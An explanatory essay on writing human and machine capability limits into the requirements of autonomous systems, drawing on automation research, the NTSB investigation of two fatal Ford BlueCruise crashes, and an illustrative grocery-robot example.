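# Building the limits of people and machines into the requirements of autonomous systems

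## What capability limits are and where requirements come from

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions, within some range of conditions, without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery robots and unmanned aircraft that fly their own routes. Nearly all of them still depend on people to monitor them, respond to requests for help or take over when they can't handle a situation. But people get bored, tired and rushed, and the machines encounter situations their makers didn't prepare them for. Human-systems engineering tries to write these limits into the system's specification before anyone designs the details, rather than leaving engineers to discover them once the system is in service.

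The word "autonomous" is hard to define. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, explained it with a thermostat in a 2021 Carnegie Council podcast. An ordinary thermostat is automated because it follows a fixed rule, turning on the heat when the room falls below the set temperature. An autonomous one would estimate what the owner wants from the time of day, the owner's routine and whether they have a sweater on, and it could be wrong. That error does little harm in a living room, but the same kind of error can kill when a car's software has to estimate whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian.

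*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two senses of "autonomous": self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task unaided, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other. The consequences of a mistake were so serious that NASA did not trust the early Mars rovers to use all their abilities, and a large team of engineers directed them closely instead. It is more dangerous for a machine to have more freedom than ability. Bradshaw and colleagues also insist that no machine is autonomous in every setting. A home thermostat, for example, runs unattended for years in a hallway but would be useless outdoors in Antarctica. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it hides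 whether a vehicle depends on anyone outside it. It is probably too late to get rid of the word, but it means little unless the task and setting are specified.

A capability limit is a condition beyond which a person or a machine no longer does its task reliably enough. For the thermostat, the Antarctic cold is such a limit. According to vigilance studies cited in Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The reliability required depends on the consequences of failure, so someone has to decide it for each task.

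A rover and the engineers who direct it form a socio-technical system, meaning people, their organisation and their technology treated as one system that succeeds or fails together. The boundary includes all three because the whole can fail even when every part works. *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 600 points in about ten minutes. It attributes the crash to interactions between different firms' trading programs rather than to a software bug. One urgent sale of futures contracts worth $4.1 billion set off the programs, and their reactions to one another produced conditions that none of their owners had foreseen. The paper criticises engineering methods for mostly treating human and organisational matters as outside the system.

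A requirement is a testable statement of what a system must do, or how well it must do it, that the parties agree on before detailed design. Suppose a company's small robots carry groceries along pavements and across roads while people supervise them from an office. (The company is invented and its figures are illustrative.) One requirement might be "The robot stays at the kerb if it has had no contact with its supervisor for one second", which a tester can check by cutting the connection. "The robot must be safe" is too vague to test, so it is not a requirement. A capability limit must also be turned into something testable. Given the half-hour limit on attention, the company might require that no supervisor watch quiet screens for more than twenty minutes at a stretch.

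### From concept to use

Engineers divide the life of a system into stages. In SEBoK's *Generic Life Cycle Model*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, each stage ends at a decision gate, where stakeholders choose whether to go on, stay in the current stage, change the scope or stop. The names of the stages vary between industries, but a simple version runs from concept through requirements, design, building and testing to use, and each stage rules out some choices.

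The concept stage begins when a person or an organisation decides to put money into a new system. This stage sets the system's purpose and rough setting, such as delivering groceries on suburban pavements. It often sets less visible limits too. For example, a business plan that works only with one supervisor for many robots limits how much attention each robot will get, even though nobody has yet asked whether that is enough.

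Some requirements come from what customers want, some from the law, and some from the setting, such as the width of the roads or the winter light. Projects tend to miss the requirements that come from what the people and the machine cannot do. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (Cummings, 2023) describes requirements development as partly the assignment of responsibilities to people and to computers. Whoever writes "the robot detects approaching vehicles" gives that job to the robot and in effect tells everyone else that they need not do it.

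In the design stage, engineers choose the sensors, software, supervisors' screens and staffing that will meet the requirements. NASA's *Exploration Systems Engineering*, a course on how the agency runs its projects, places a preliminary design review before the final design work. The review combines requirements, design and operations into the "design-to" baseline, the agreed version from which everyone then works. This baseline therefore fixes how people will run the system as well as the hardware, even if the team has not yet thought about its supervisors.

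During the building stage, developers produce the hardware and the code. If a component learns from examples, they also choose the training data, which largely determine what the component will recognise. Testers then compare the finished system with its requirements. If a duty was left out of the requirements, nobody tests for it, and the omission goes unnoticed. Once the system is in use, the company hires and trains its staff, and daily routines become established.

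Software teams seldom go through these steps just once. They release, revise and release again, so the sequence arguably describes building bridges better than writing code. Cummings grants that this style of work is now standard and in theory involves users earlier, but she worries that in practice it has come to favour speed and "good enough" releases. A change that looks small to a programmer may alter the supervisor's job considerably, so the division of work between people and machines needs to be reconsidered with every such release, though teams may not do so.

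### Watching, helping and driving

In supervisory control, a person monitors an automated system and intervenes when needed, whereas in remote control the person steers. In the Carnegie Council podcast, Cummings described how the US Air Force learned this difference through expensive lessons with its drones. Pilots in trailers some 4,000 miles from their targets resented no longer flying the aircraft, so the Air Force let them take off and land by remote control, although the automation did both much better. Network delays added to the half-second or so that a person needs to see a problem and react. The automation now handles takeoff and landing while people supervise, a role Cummings likens to coaching.

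SAE International's standard sorts driving automation for road vehicles into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to how the driver and the system divide the work. At level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, while the driver constantly watches the road, supervises the system and responds to whatever it misses. At level 4, the system does all of the driving within a stated operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Inside that domain, a level 4 system also performs its own fallback, the action that keeps it safe when it reaches a limit, such as pulling over and stopping, so nobody on board has to watch. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* (2026), lists BMW, Ford and Tesla among the makers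 of level 2 cars and dates the first level 4 taxi service, Waymo's, to 2020.

The levels describe roles, and people can neglect a role. SAE International notes that a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Level 2 therefore means that the driver must watch the road. Whether drivers can do so for hours while the car does nearly everything depends on their capability limits, which a classification cannot determine.

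Level 4 systems still involve people. A driverless car that meets something it cannot handle may contact a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who gives it information or advice while the car keeps doing the driving. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and the assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. SAE International uses the verb "supervise" only for drivers at levels 1 and 2, but the assistant is also doing supervisory control in the broader engineering sense. In August 2026 AVSC (2026), an industry consortium for automated vehicles, published voluntary guidance on training and assessing these assistants and on the human factors of their work. The guidance appeared about six years after the first driverless taxi service. Operators presumably had their own rules in the meantime, but the industry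 had no common baseline for a job its vehicles depended on.

### How the problem arose

Bradshaw and colleagues date human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, to around the time of the First World War. During and just after the Second World War, researchers began to list what people and machines each do well, hoping to divide the work between them rationally. Fitts's list is the famous example. Automation then spread through factories and cockpits, largely on the assumption that each task given to a machine left people with one task fewer.

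Bainbridge attacked that assumption in a 1983 paper about process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable will try to remove the operator. But designers make errors too, and the operator has to deal with them. The operator is also left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These are mostly watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

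Monitoring and taking over are both harder than they look. The half-hour limit on attention rules out watching for rare faults by eye, so an alarm has to do it, and then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again at the controls. The operator also has to take over just when something is wrong with the process and controlling it needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. It is also odd to ask a person to check decisions that the company gave to a computer because the computer makes them better.

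She did not reject automation, and wrote that shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and cheap. Her last irony was that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs a person, may need the largest investment in training that person. Her five-page paper draws on other people's studies, with no new experiment, and the plants it discusses were far simpler than a modern car, but its questions are still relevant. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, returned to them with case studies from three fields to find out where the ironies persisted.

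Changes in the machines have since made the designer's position worse. Bainbridge had in mind computers that followed written rules. A learned component, such as a neural network that recognises objects in camera images, takes its behaviour from examples, and it can fail on an input that differs only slightly from them. Cummings cites a demonstration in which a little tape on a speed limit sign led a Tesla to go at 85 miles per hour where the limit was 35. A reviewer could not have found this fault by checking the rules, because no engineer had written one for that sign.

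### The latent functionality gap

Cummings is concerned with leftover tasks that nobody knows about, unlike those Bainbridge describes, which the designer knew were left over. When engineers assume during requirements development that a machine is more capable than it is, they create what she calls a latent functionality gap, a task for which no one has the time, tools or training because the machine is supposed to do it. The gap is latent because it causes no trouble until the machine meets conditions it cannot handle. The task then falls to whichever person is nearest.

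Her example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver on board. The designers had chosen not to alert the driver when the vision software had trouble identifying a possible hazard. They had also given the car no way to detect a distracted driver. Neither function had been considered an important requirement. So besides keeping a general watch, the driver had to notice without an alert that the software was failing to identify a hazard, and then act in whatever time was left. Cummings holds that the two design decisions led directly to the death. That is a little too strong, since an attentive driver might have prevented it. But based on Bainbridge's paper, one would expect a driver to become inattentive after long, uneventful watching, and the design made no allowance for this.

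People can easily overlook this kind of extra human work because they see that automation removes some work. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that handing tasks to a machine also creates new mental work for people, often at the wrong times.

One can accept all this without sharing Cummings's very pessimistic view of neural networks in general. She said in the podcast that a safety-critical system that relies on one will never work as its makers claim unless it can also reason from the top down, as people do. Driverless taxi services seem to be evidence against this. But overestimating a single function is enough to create the gap, and people overestimate good machines at least as much as bad ones. Her article is a perspective piece with one accident as its main illustration, and it doesn't show how common such gaps are. It lists fourteen matters for requirements writers to settle, including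 where the technology is brittle, what new tasks that brittleness will create, how time pressure will affect the person's decisions, and where the competence of both person and machine ends, but it doesn't explain how to settle them.

### Two ways to cross a road

The grocery robots are an example of this choice. Each robot travels at walking pace, carries cameras and has a mobile data link to an office, where one supervisor looks after several robots. Crossing a road is the dangerous part of every trip. The company is considering two designs.

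In "ask when unsure", the robot stops at the kerb and its software calculates how likely it is that the road is clear. The robot crosses if the score is high enough. Otherwise it waits and calls the supervisor, who looks at the video and decides. This is close to remote assistance as SAE International defines it for road vehicles. The supervisor gets few calls and can look after many robots. But the robot counts as unsure only when the score is below a threshold, so if the software mistakes a moving cyclist for a parked bicycle and the score stays high, the robot crosses without anyone checking. When the robot does call, the supervisor has probably been busy with another robot on another street, and has to understand the situation without having seen what led up to it.

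In "confirm every crossing", the robot stops at every kerb, sends its video to the supervisor and waits for approval before moving. This gives a person the chance to see the cyclist, whatever the software's score. But the supervisor receives many requests, nearly all of them for roads that are clear, and after approving a long run of these may look less carefully at the next. The delay that Cummings described for remote control is also a problem, because the road can change between the image on the screen and the robot's first movement.

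Even the central requirement differs between the two designs. For "ask when unsure", the company must state a limit on how often a robot may start an unsafe crossing without first calling. For "confirm every crossing", it must state how many requests a supervisor may receive in an hour, and how many out of a hundred unsafe crossings the supervisor must still refuse at the end of a shift.

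## Why limits found late are hard to repair

The grocery company can still choose either design because it has built nothing yet. Ford's BlueCruise was already in use in early 2024, when two of the company's electric cars drove at highway speed into vehicles that had stopped in the road. Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, a level 2 system that allows hands-free driving. The fullest account is *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

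On the evening of 24 February, one of the Fords was travelling at 74.7 mph when it hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of an interstate highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, at about 3:15 a.m., the other Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. It hit a Hyundai whose driver had apparently stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota, and both of those drivers died. In each crash, neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself braked or steered away, although a driver ahead had seen the obstacle and swerved around it.

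Each crash was a joint failure, meaning that the machine made an error and the person whose job was to catch it missed it. On both nights, the car and the driver reached their different limits at the same time.

### What the car could not do

BlueCruise controls speed with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. Above 65 mph, it does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this deliberately, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, can still act at higher speeds, but only when radar and camera together detect a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems to reach that confidence about a stationary vehicle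 at highway speed in the dark. In Philadelphia, the car registered the Hyundai as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, about 49 feet away, and even then did not brake.

The NTSB concluded that both situations were probably beyond the capabilities of the cars' collision-avoidance systems. Both also went beyond what safety-rating programmes tested. When Ford built these cars, the main European programmes tested emergency braking against a stopped car at no more than about 50 mph and the American ones at only 25 mph, although hands-free BlueCruise worked at up to 80 mph.

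So between 65 and 80 mph, Ford had left the job of reacting to a stopped vehicle almost entirely to the driver. This was a leftover task of the sort Bainbridge described, since the engineers knew about it. But the driver had less chance of knowing, so for the driver the gap was effectively latent. Ford warned in the owner's manual that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system and that detection can be worse at night, but it did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

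### What the driver monitor missed

Ford foresaw that drivers would look away. A camera on the steering column follows the driver's eyes and head, and the car gives an alert if the driver looks away from the road for five seconds straight. If the driver doesn't respond, the alerts become more urgent and the car eventually slows down. But glancing at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds restarts the count.

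The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the five seconds before he hit the Honda, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, or one second in total. Each look at the road restarted the count, and the software rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

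The monitor had worked earlier in the drive, alerting him 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds before the crash, so he had plenty of time to change lanes after the second alert. Nobody knows what he did right after that alert, because the monitor kept only the last five seconds of gaze data, but he presumably looked up and then went back to the screen.

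The NTSB calculates that the San Antonio driver looked away for a total of 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, now asks for monitors that add up short glances. They count a driver as distracted after ten seconds of looking away within any 30-second period, and the count resets only after the driver looks ahead for two full seconds. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded that limit before the crash, but it is less clear that another alert would have helped, since he had just received two.

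In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver as looking at the windshield for all of the last five seconds, but a single photograph from the same camera shows her holding what looks like a phone, apparently at the top of the steering wheel. The investigators had another driver sit in the same posture in another Mach-E and look at a phone held there. The monitor consistently classified him as looking at the windshield. From its position on the steering column, the camera couldn't see anything between the top of the wheel and the glass.

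That driver was also drunk. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver impaired, and cannabis may have impaired her further. She might have crashed in any car. Ford had not designed the monitor to detect drunkenness or drowsiness. Ford does offer a separate function that detects drowsiness from irregular steering, but it works only while the driver is steering, and not during hands-free driving.

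The San Antonio crash is therefore the better evidence about automation. The Ford driver was sober, and according to the investigators he understood what BlueCruise could and could not do. Alcohol may have played a part there too, since the Honda's driver had a very high blood alcohol level, which might explain why he had stopped.

### Nothing broke

Apart from the monitor, the NTSB faulted four of Ford's design choices. Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise was running. They could use BlueCruise without the function that keeps the car near the posted speed limit, or set that function as much as 20 mph above the limit. They could also drive hands-free through roadworks with a reduced speed limit.

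Some of these choices mattered more than others. Neither driver had switched off emergency braking. Speed mattered much more in Philadelphia than in San Antonio, where the car was only about 5 mph over the limit. At 45 mph, the Philadelphia driver could have had the Hyundai in view for nearly eight seconds instead of about five, and the collision-avoidance system would have been more likely to help. The investigators also gave Ford some credit for confining hands-free driving to mapped highways and for monitoring the driver's eyes instead of relying only on a steering-wheel sensor.

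Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations, as Skores (2026) reported in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. The point about defects is fair. Someone had set the timer to restart after 0.2 seconds, and the cruise control was designed not to slow for a stationary vehicle at that speed, so if every part worked as specified, the fault was in the specification.

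Ford can also point to the billion hands-free miles that drivers have covered with BlueCruise in five years, according to Dnistran, in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. But the mileage means little without a crash rate for similar trips driven by hand, and the official count of crashes is probably incomplete. The NTSB cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that cars with level 2 systems did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. That study covered older Nissans and BMWs, so it doesn't settle whether BlueCruise lowers crash rates. It is quite possible that BlueCruise is about as safe overall as ordinary driving and that these three people would nevertheless be alive if Ford had set the system's limits differently.

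Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, had no check on its safety driver's attention. In *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, Cummings identifies two functions that nobody treated as important requirements before the car killed a pedestrian in 2018: alerting the safety driver when the vision software struggled to identify a possible threat, and detecting a distracted safety driver. Ford's BlueCruise had something like the second function, but it still failed because its time limits were wrong. "The car alerts the driver after five unbroken seconds of looking away" is a testable requirement, and BlueCruise would probably pass the test. But a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer, and that limit has little to do with how long a person must look at a car to see that it isn't moving.

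### The case for settling limits early

The argument for dealing with such limits at the start of a project goes roughly like this:

1. Early choices fix the sensors, the staffing and the roles.
2. Those choices create tasks for people or take tasks away from them.
3. People do some of these tasks badly, and warnings or training added later cannot change that.

If all of this is true, then while a team is still choosing sensors, staff and roles, it should ask what its people and machines cannot do. Each step in this argument is plausible, but some are better supported than others.

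Companies settle the roles of people and machines very early, often for reasons that have little to do with the people who will fill them, and can change them later only with difficulty. Ford had argued for years that partial automation was too difficult because drivers must stay attentive, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. In the late 2010s, as full self-driving proved hard and expensive, the company turned to a system that would control steering and speed with a driver in charge. That decision made the driver a monitor before anyone had to decide how long a driver may look away.

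There is good evidence that design choices change what people have to do, even when the choice seems to be about something else. The NTSB cites research comparing level 2 cars that hold the centre of the lane precisely with others that share the steering with the driver and wander a little. Drivers stay more engaged in the cars that wander, perhaps because they can feel that the car is imperfect. In another study, drivers did considerably more things besides driving when they used a manufacturer's newer system, which steered for longer without interruption than its older one. An engineer who improves lane-keeping for comfort may therefore also make it harder for the driver to keep watching the road.

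The claim about warnings and training is the most doubtful, because training works for many things. Ford's research is a useful test. The Wall Street Journal reports that in 2018 Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' equivalent system. A quarter of them wrongly believed that the car would correct itself if its steering failed and it left the lane, and 80% missed the first flashing light telling them to take the wheel, although they noticed later warnings. In 2019 Ford tested its own system, which was still in development, on a California highway. In that test, 60% held the mistaken belief about leaving the lane, and 10% did not respond to the first prompts to take over.

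Ford then improved the dashboard graphics and the wording of the alerts. It says that nearly all participants in its tests before the launch understood the critical features after a single drive. If so, instruction can quickly correct most misunderstanding. But the San Antonio driver understood the system too. The NTSB says people come to trust such a car on a straight, quiet road because they have seen it drive there many times without trouble. Training can teach drivers that they can't rely on the car to avoid a crash, but it can do much less about their correct belief that nothing will probably happen in the next five seconds.

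Warnings also lose their effect with repetition. In a study of a level 2 system that required hands on the wheel, drivers triggered the first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, often enough to make it a routine part of the drive.

Late training can fix ignorance and lack of practice, but it does little when a task is hard because it is dull or because the person has too little time. A grocery robot's supervisor who mistakes sun glare on the video for a clear road can learn to recognise glare. But if the company discovers in its first month of business that supervisors need ten seconds for each decision and have only three, it has to change the number of robots, the number of people or the job.

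### What late repair costs

Engineers often make the same case in terms of money, claiming that a mistake in the requirements costs very little to correct on paper and many times more once the system is in service. Estimates of the multiplier vary, and software researchers have disputed whether the rule holds for code in general. A single multiplier for a whole autonomous system would be misleading anyway, because software, hardware and roles are hard to change for different reasons. BlueCruise has an example of each.

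The reset time of the driver monitor is a number in software, so an engineer could presumably change it from 0.2 seconds to 2 seconds in a few minutes. Finding out whether the new setting works well takes more work, since a car that chimes constantly may annoy its driver without making the driver safer. Until someone finds out, the old setting stays in use and people may get hurt.

A software repair can be installed quickly and still be in doubt a year later, as happened with Waymo's driverless taxis. The taxis had been passing school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo reported that it had updated all the affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall in December. But Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)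 identified in its investigation happened after the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new review, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the remedy was adequate and why the violations had continued.

The problem with the camera on Ford's steering column is its hardware. No software can make it capture a phone outside its field of view. Better software might pick up clues from the driver's eyes, but the obvious remedy is to move the camera or add another, which is much easier during design than in a car someone already owns. The NTSB asked Ford to revise the driver monitor and BlueCruise in new vehicles. If Ford does only that, owners of existing cars will keep the monitor they have.

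Roles can be easy to change technically but very hard to change in practice. Ford could probably restrict hands-free driving to 65 mph with a software update. Cruise control would then no longer ignore every stationary vehicle, although it would still depend on the sensors to recognise one. But drivers subscribe to BlueCruise to take their hands off the wheel on highways, so many would feel, with some justification, that Ford had taken away what they paid for.

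The same thing can happen in an office. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grocery company has 120 robots and ten supervisors, and has chosen "confirm every crossing". It needs supervisors to refuse 95 out of every 100 unsafe crossings, but a check after the launch finds that they refuse 90 in the first hour of a shift and 70 in the last. Shorter shifts would help only with the last hour. Doubling the number of supervisors would give each one more time, but the company set its delivery price on the assumption of ten. It can't safely switch to "ask when unsure" because the robots' software was never good enough to decide when to call, and the fleet has no spare sensor that might improve it. Testing the job on a handful of people with recorded video before setting the price would have taken perhaps two weeks.

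The financial argument for addressing limits early is therefore strong for roles and hardware. For software, it depends on how cheaply the team can test a change and how the fault affects the public until it is fixed.

### Requirements debt

Frequent software changes also lead to requirements debt, a slow accumulation of requirements that are incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or out of date. The idea of debt comes from programming, where a shortcut saves time today and causes extra work later. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers, most of them working in or around the Swedish car industry, about the software that lets a car recognise its surroundings.

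The problem can begin with a routine update. A team retrains its model on new data and the model behaves a little differently, but nobody revises the requirement that described the old behaviour. Saeeda and Abraham call the growing difference between the requirement and the model's behaviour semantic drift. The acceptance tests still follow the old requirement, so passing them means less than before. The next update arrives before anyone has finished checking the last, so a backlog forms. One interviewee remarked that "even the same hardware can behave differently because of new software".

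Better sensors can have the same effect. A new camera or laser scanner changes the range, resolution or field of view, so the software that combines the sensor data needs recalibrating. If the team postpones that work or updates only some of the documents, parts of the system will rely on different assumptions about what the car can detect.

New abilities also bring requirements that nobody writes down. If a system that used to detect objects starts to predict where they will go, someone ought to specify how far ahead it must predict, how accurately and with what confidence. If people just assume reasonable values, there is no requirement to test the system against. This looks like an early stage of Cummings's latent functionality gap, although Saeeda and Abraham write mainly about the engineering and less about the person who would have to compensate for the gap.

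The drift can directly affect that person. Suppose the grocery robots call a supervisor whenever the software's score for a clear road falls below 0.9, and the company has staffed its office for the resulting number of calls. After retraining, the model gives every road a higher score, including roads that are not clear. The system still meets the requirement as written, with the threshold at 0.9. But supervisors get fewer calls, which may be welcome, and more robots cross when they shouldn't.

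Sixteen interviews can show how such debt arises, but not how common it is or what it costs, and the paper gives no cost figures. Saeeda and Abraham also chose the debt labels themselves when they sorted the interviewees' answers. Still, the mechanisms are plausible, and they suggest that software changes take more work than they seem to, because each edit may be quick while the unfinished checks pile up. Setting requirements early is therefore not enough, since a limit that the team recorded carefully two years ago may no longer be accurate if the machine has changed.

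### Limits that nobody can know yet

A serious objection to this approach is that a team cannot measure how often its robot misses a cyclist before it has a robot, or observe a supervisor's tenth month in the job until someone has worked there for ten months. Machine limits also keep changing. From September 2029, a US standard will require automatic braking in most new cars to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, in the dark as well as by day. A requirement based on how automatic braking performed in 2022 would then be out of date. If the team treats its guesses as facts, it may end up with a heavy, expensive system that guards against the wrong things.

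The objection is much weaker for people than for machines. Human attention has not improved since Bainbridge wrote about it in 1983, and we can't expect it to. Ford did not have to wait for the crashes to learn about complacency. The Wall Street Journal found a company presentation showing that drivers in Ford's 2018 study worried they would become "too complacent or lazy behind the wheel", about three years before the full hands-free product went on sale. Ford did build safeguards, including the eye-tracking camera, but the requirement that came out of this early knowledge was too weak.

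The objection is largely right for machine limits, and the best reply is staged commitment. The team spends money, orders hardware and hires staff in steps, and takes each step only when it knows enough about the limits to justify it. The decision gates in a system's life cycle are natural points for these steps. Until someone has measured a limit, the team writes it into the requirements as an assumption and records its value, the evidence for it, the decisions that depend on it and the event that will prompt the team to test it again.

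The grocery company's record might start like this, again with invented figures:

| Assumption | Evidence so far | What depends on it | When to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors refuse 95 of 100 unsafe crossings in the last hour of a shift | None; a guess in the business plan | Number of staff, length of shifts | Before the company orders more than ten robots |
| Robots call for help at no more than 1 crossing in 20 | Video from one suburb in summer | Robots per supervisor | After every software release and before the first winter |
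| The camera detects a cyclist 40 metres away at dusk | The supplier's data sheet | Choice of camera, roads the robots may cross | Before the company settles the design of the robot's body |

The 40 metres is roughly how far a cyclist at 25 km/h travels while the robot crosses the road. At walking pace, about 1.4 metres per second, the robot needs nearly six seconds to cross a road eight metres wide. A car at 50 km/h covers about 80 metres in that time, so a robot with this camera should not cross a road with ordinary town traffic at dusk unless something else protects it. The company can discover this before it has a working robot by writing the assumption down and working out what follows from it.

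The company can then spend in ways that make a wrong guess less costly. It buys ten robots instead of 120, rents desks by the month, and leaves room on the robot for a second camera. But short leases cost more, and the company pays for a camera bracket it may never use. If all its guesses turn out to be right, this extra spending will have been unnecessary.

Improvements need new tests too. If better software cuts the calls from one crossing in 20 to one in 200, the company will be tempted to give each supervisor more robots. The supervisors will then know less about each street and expect more strongly that the road is clear. The old measurement of how well they refuse unsafe crossings will no longer apply, and they may no longer provide the margin of safety they did before.

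Staged commitment also depends on somebody being willing to stop, which is hard because problems tend to emerge when the company already has investors and a launch date. Some of the most important assumptions, such as how supervisors behave after a year of clear roads, will still be untested when the service opens. Cummings recommends routine testing after release, with people in the loop, whenever there is a "meaningful" change to the software or the surroundings, but she concedes in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* that meaningful software changes still need a definition. The grocery company could adopt its own. It could, for example, treat a release as meaningful if, on the same recorded crossings, it changes the number of calls by more than a tenth or lets through any unsafe crossing that the previous version would have referred to a supervisor.

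## Human limits and how to turn them into numbers

The first assumption on the grocery company's list was a guess that supervisors refuse 95 of 100 unsafe crossings in the last hour of a shift. The company could make a better guess before hiring anyone, because researchers have studied people's limits for decades. People become less attentive during quiet work, need time to get back into a task, believe a machine even when it is wrong, lose skills they don't use, and can supervise only so many machines at once. A requirement can state each of these limits as a number, but the obvious number is often misleading.

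### Fading attention

Ron McLeod, a retired human-factors specialist who once worked for Shell, bought a car in 2022 that could drive itself. The sellers explained the indicators and the radio but not the automated driving. On a motorway near his home, the speed drops from 70 mph to 40 for a sharp bend, and he did not know whether the car would slow down for it on an icy day. The experience led him to write *Transitioning to Autonomy* (2026), a book on the psychology of supervising machines. In an interview that the Costa Rican newspaper El Financiero republished from Knowable Magazine, he argues that the automation's reliability causes the trouble, because it leaves the driver little to do, and people struggle to follow a task that does not occupy the mind.

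Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next, can fade when people have too much to do as well as when they are bored, as Cummings and Mitchell (2008) point out in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. They built a simulation in which one person supervised four unmanned aircraft on a bombing mission. The aircraft followed their planned routes, while the person changed the plans when something unexpected happened and gave the orders to arm and fire. An aircraft that needed help might have to wait because the person was busy with another one, was still working out what to do, or had not noticed the problem. Failure to notice caused the most delay. Such a delay can last from seconds to minutes because the person doesn't know there is a problem to deal with.

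A designer can therefore specify how long a watch may last, what share of problems the person must notice near the end, and how quickly. The grocery company might require that in the last five minutes of a twenty-minute watch, supervisors notice 19 out of 20 stalled robots within ten seconds. An average over the whole watch would hide the decline. The test also has to keep problems rare, because someone who sees a stalled robot every two minutes will stay alert. With one staged fault per watch, 20 faults take 20 watches, so the test is slow and rather expensive.

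### Returning to the task

A driver who is asked to take over has to notice the request, understand the situation, choose a response, get hands and feet back to the controls, and then steer or brake. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of how long this takes, with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. They measured from the request, or from the hazard if the car gave no request, until the driver intervened. Across 520 sets of results, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds.

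Those 520 results were group averages, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People took 0.87 seconds in an experiment where they had to brake for a bright red stop sign, and nearly 20 seconds in one that gave them a 60-second countdown. People take longer when they have more time, perhaps because they check the mirrors or adjust the seat first, so 2.7 seconds is not a fixed property of drivers. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average in the studies that tested it.

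To turn a takeover time into a requirement for the car's sensors, a designer can calculate how far ahead the warning must come:

warning distance = speed × takeover time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

The Ford in San Antonio was travelling at 33.4 metres per second. Under hard braking, assumed to be 7 m/s², the car needs about 80 metres to stop. It covers another 90 metres during a 2.7-second takeover, so the warning must come about 170 metres before the obstacle. A slow takeover, assumed to last 5 seconds, raises that distance to about 247 metres. The Ford in Philadelphia registered the stopped Hyundai at about 15 metres.

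Suppose a manufacturer designs for the average driver and provides 170 metres in which to react and stop. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to start braking stops just in time. One who takes 3.2 seconds hits the obstacle at about 34 mph, and one who takes 5 seconds travels 167 metres before braking and hits it at about 73 mph. A manufacturer with many thousands of cars on the road will have many slow drivers.

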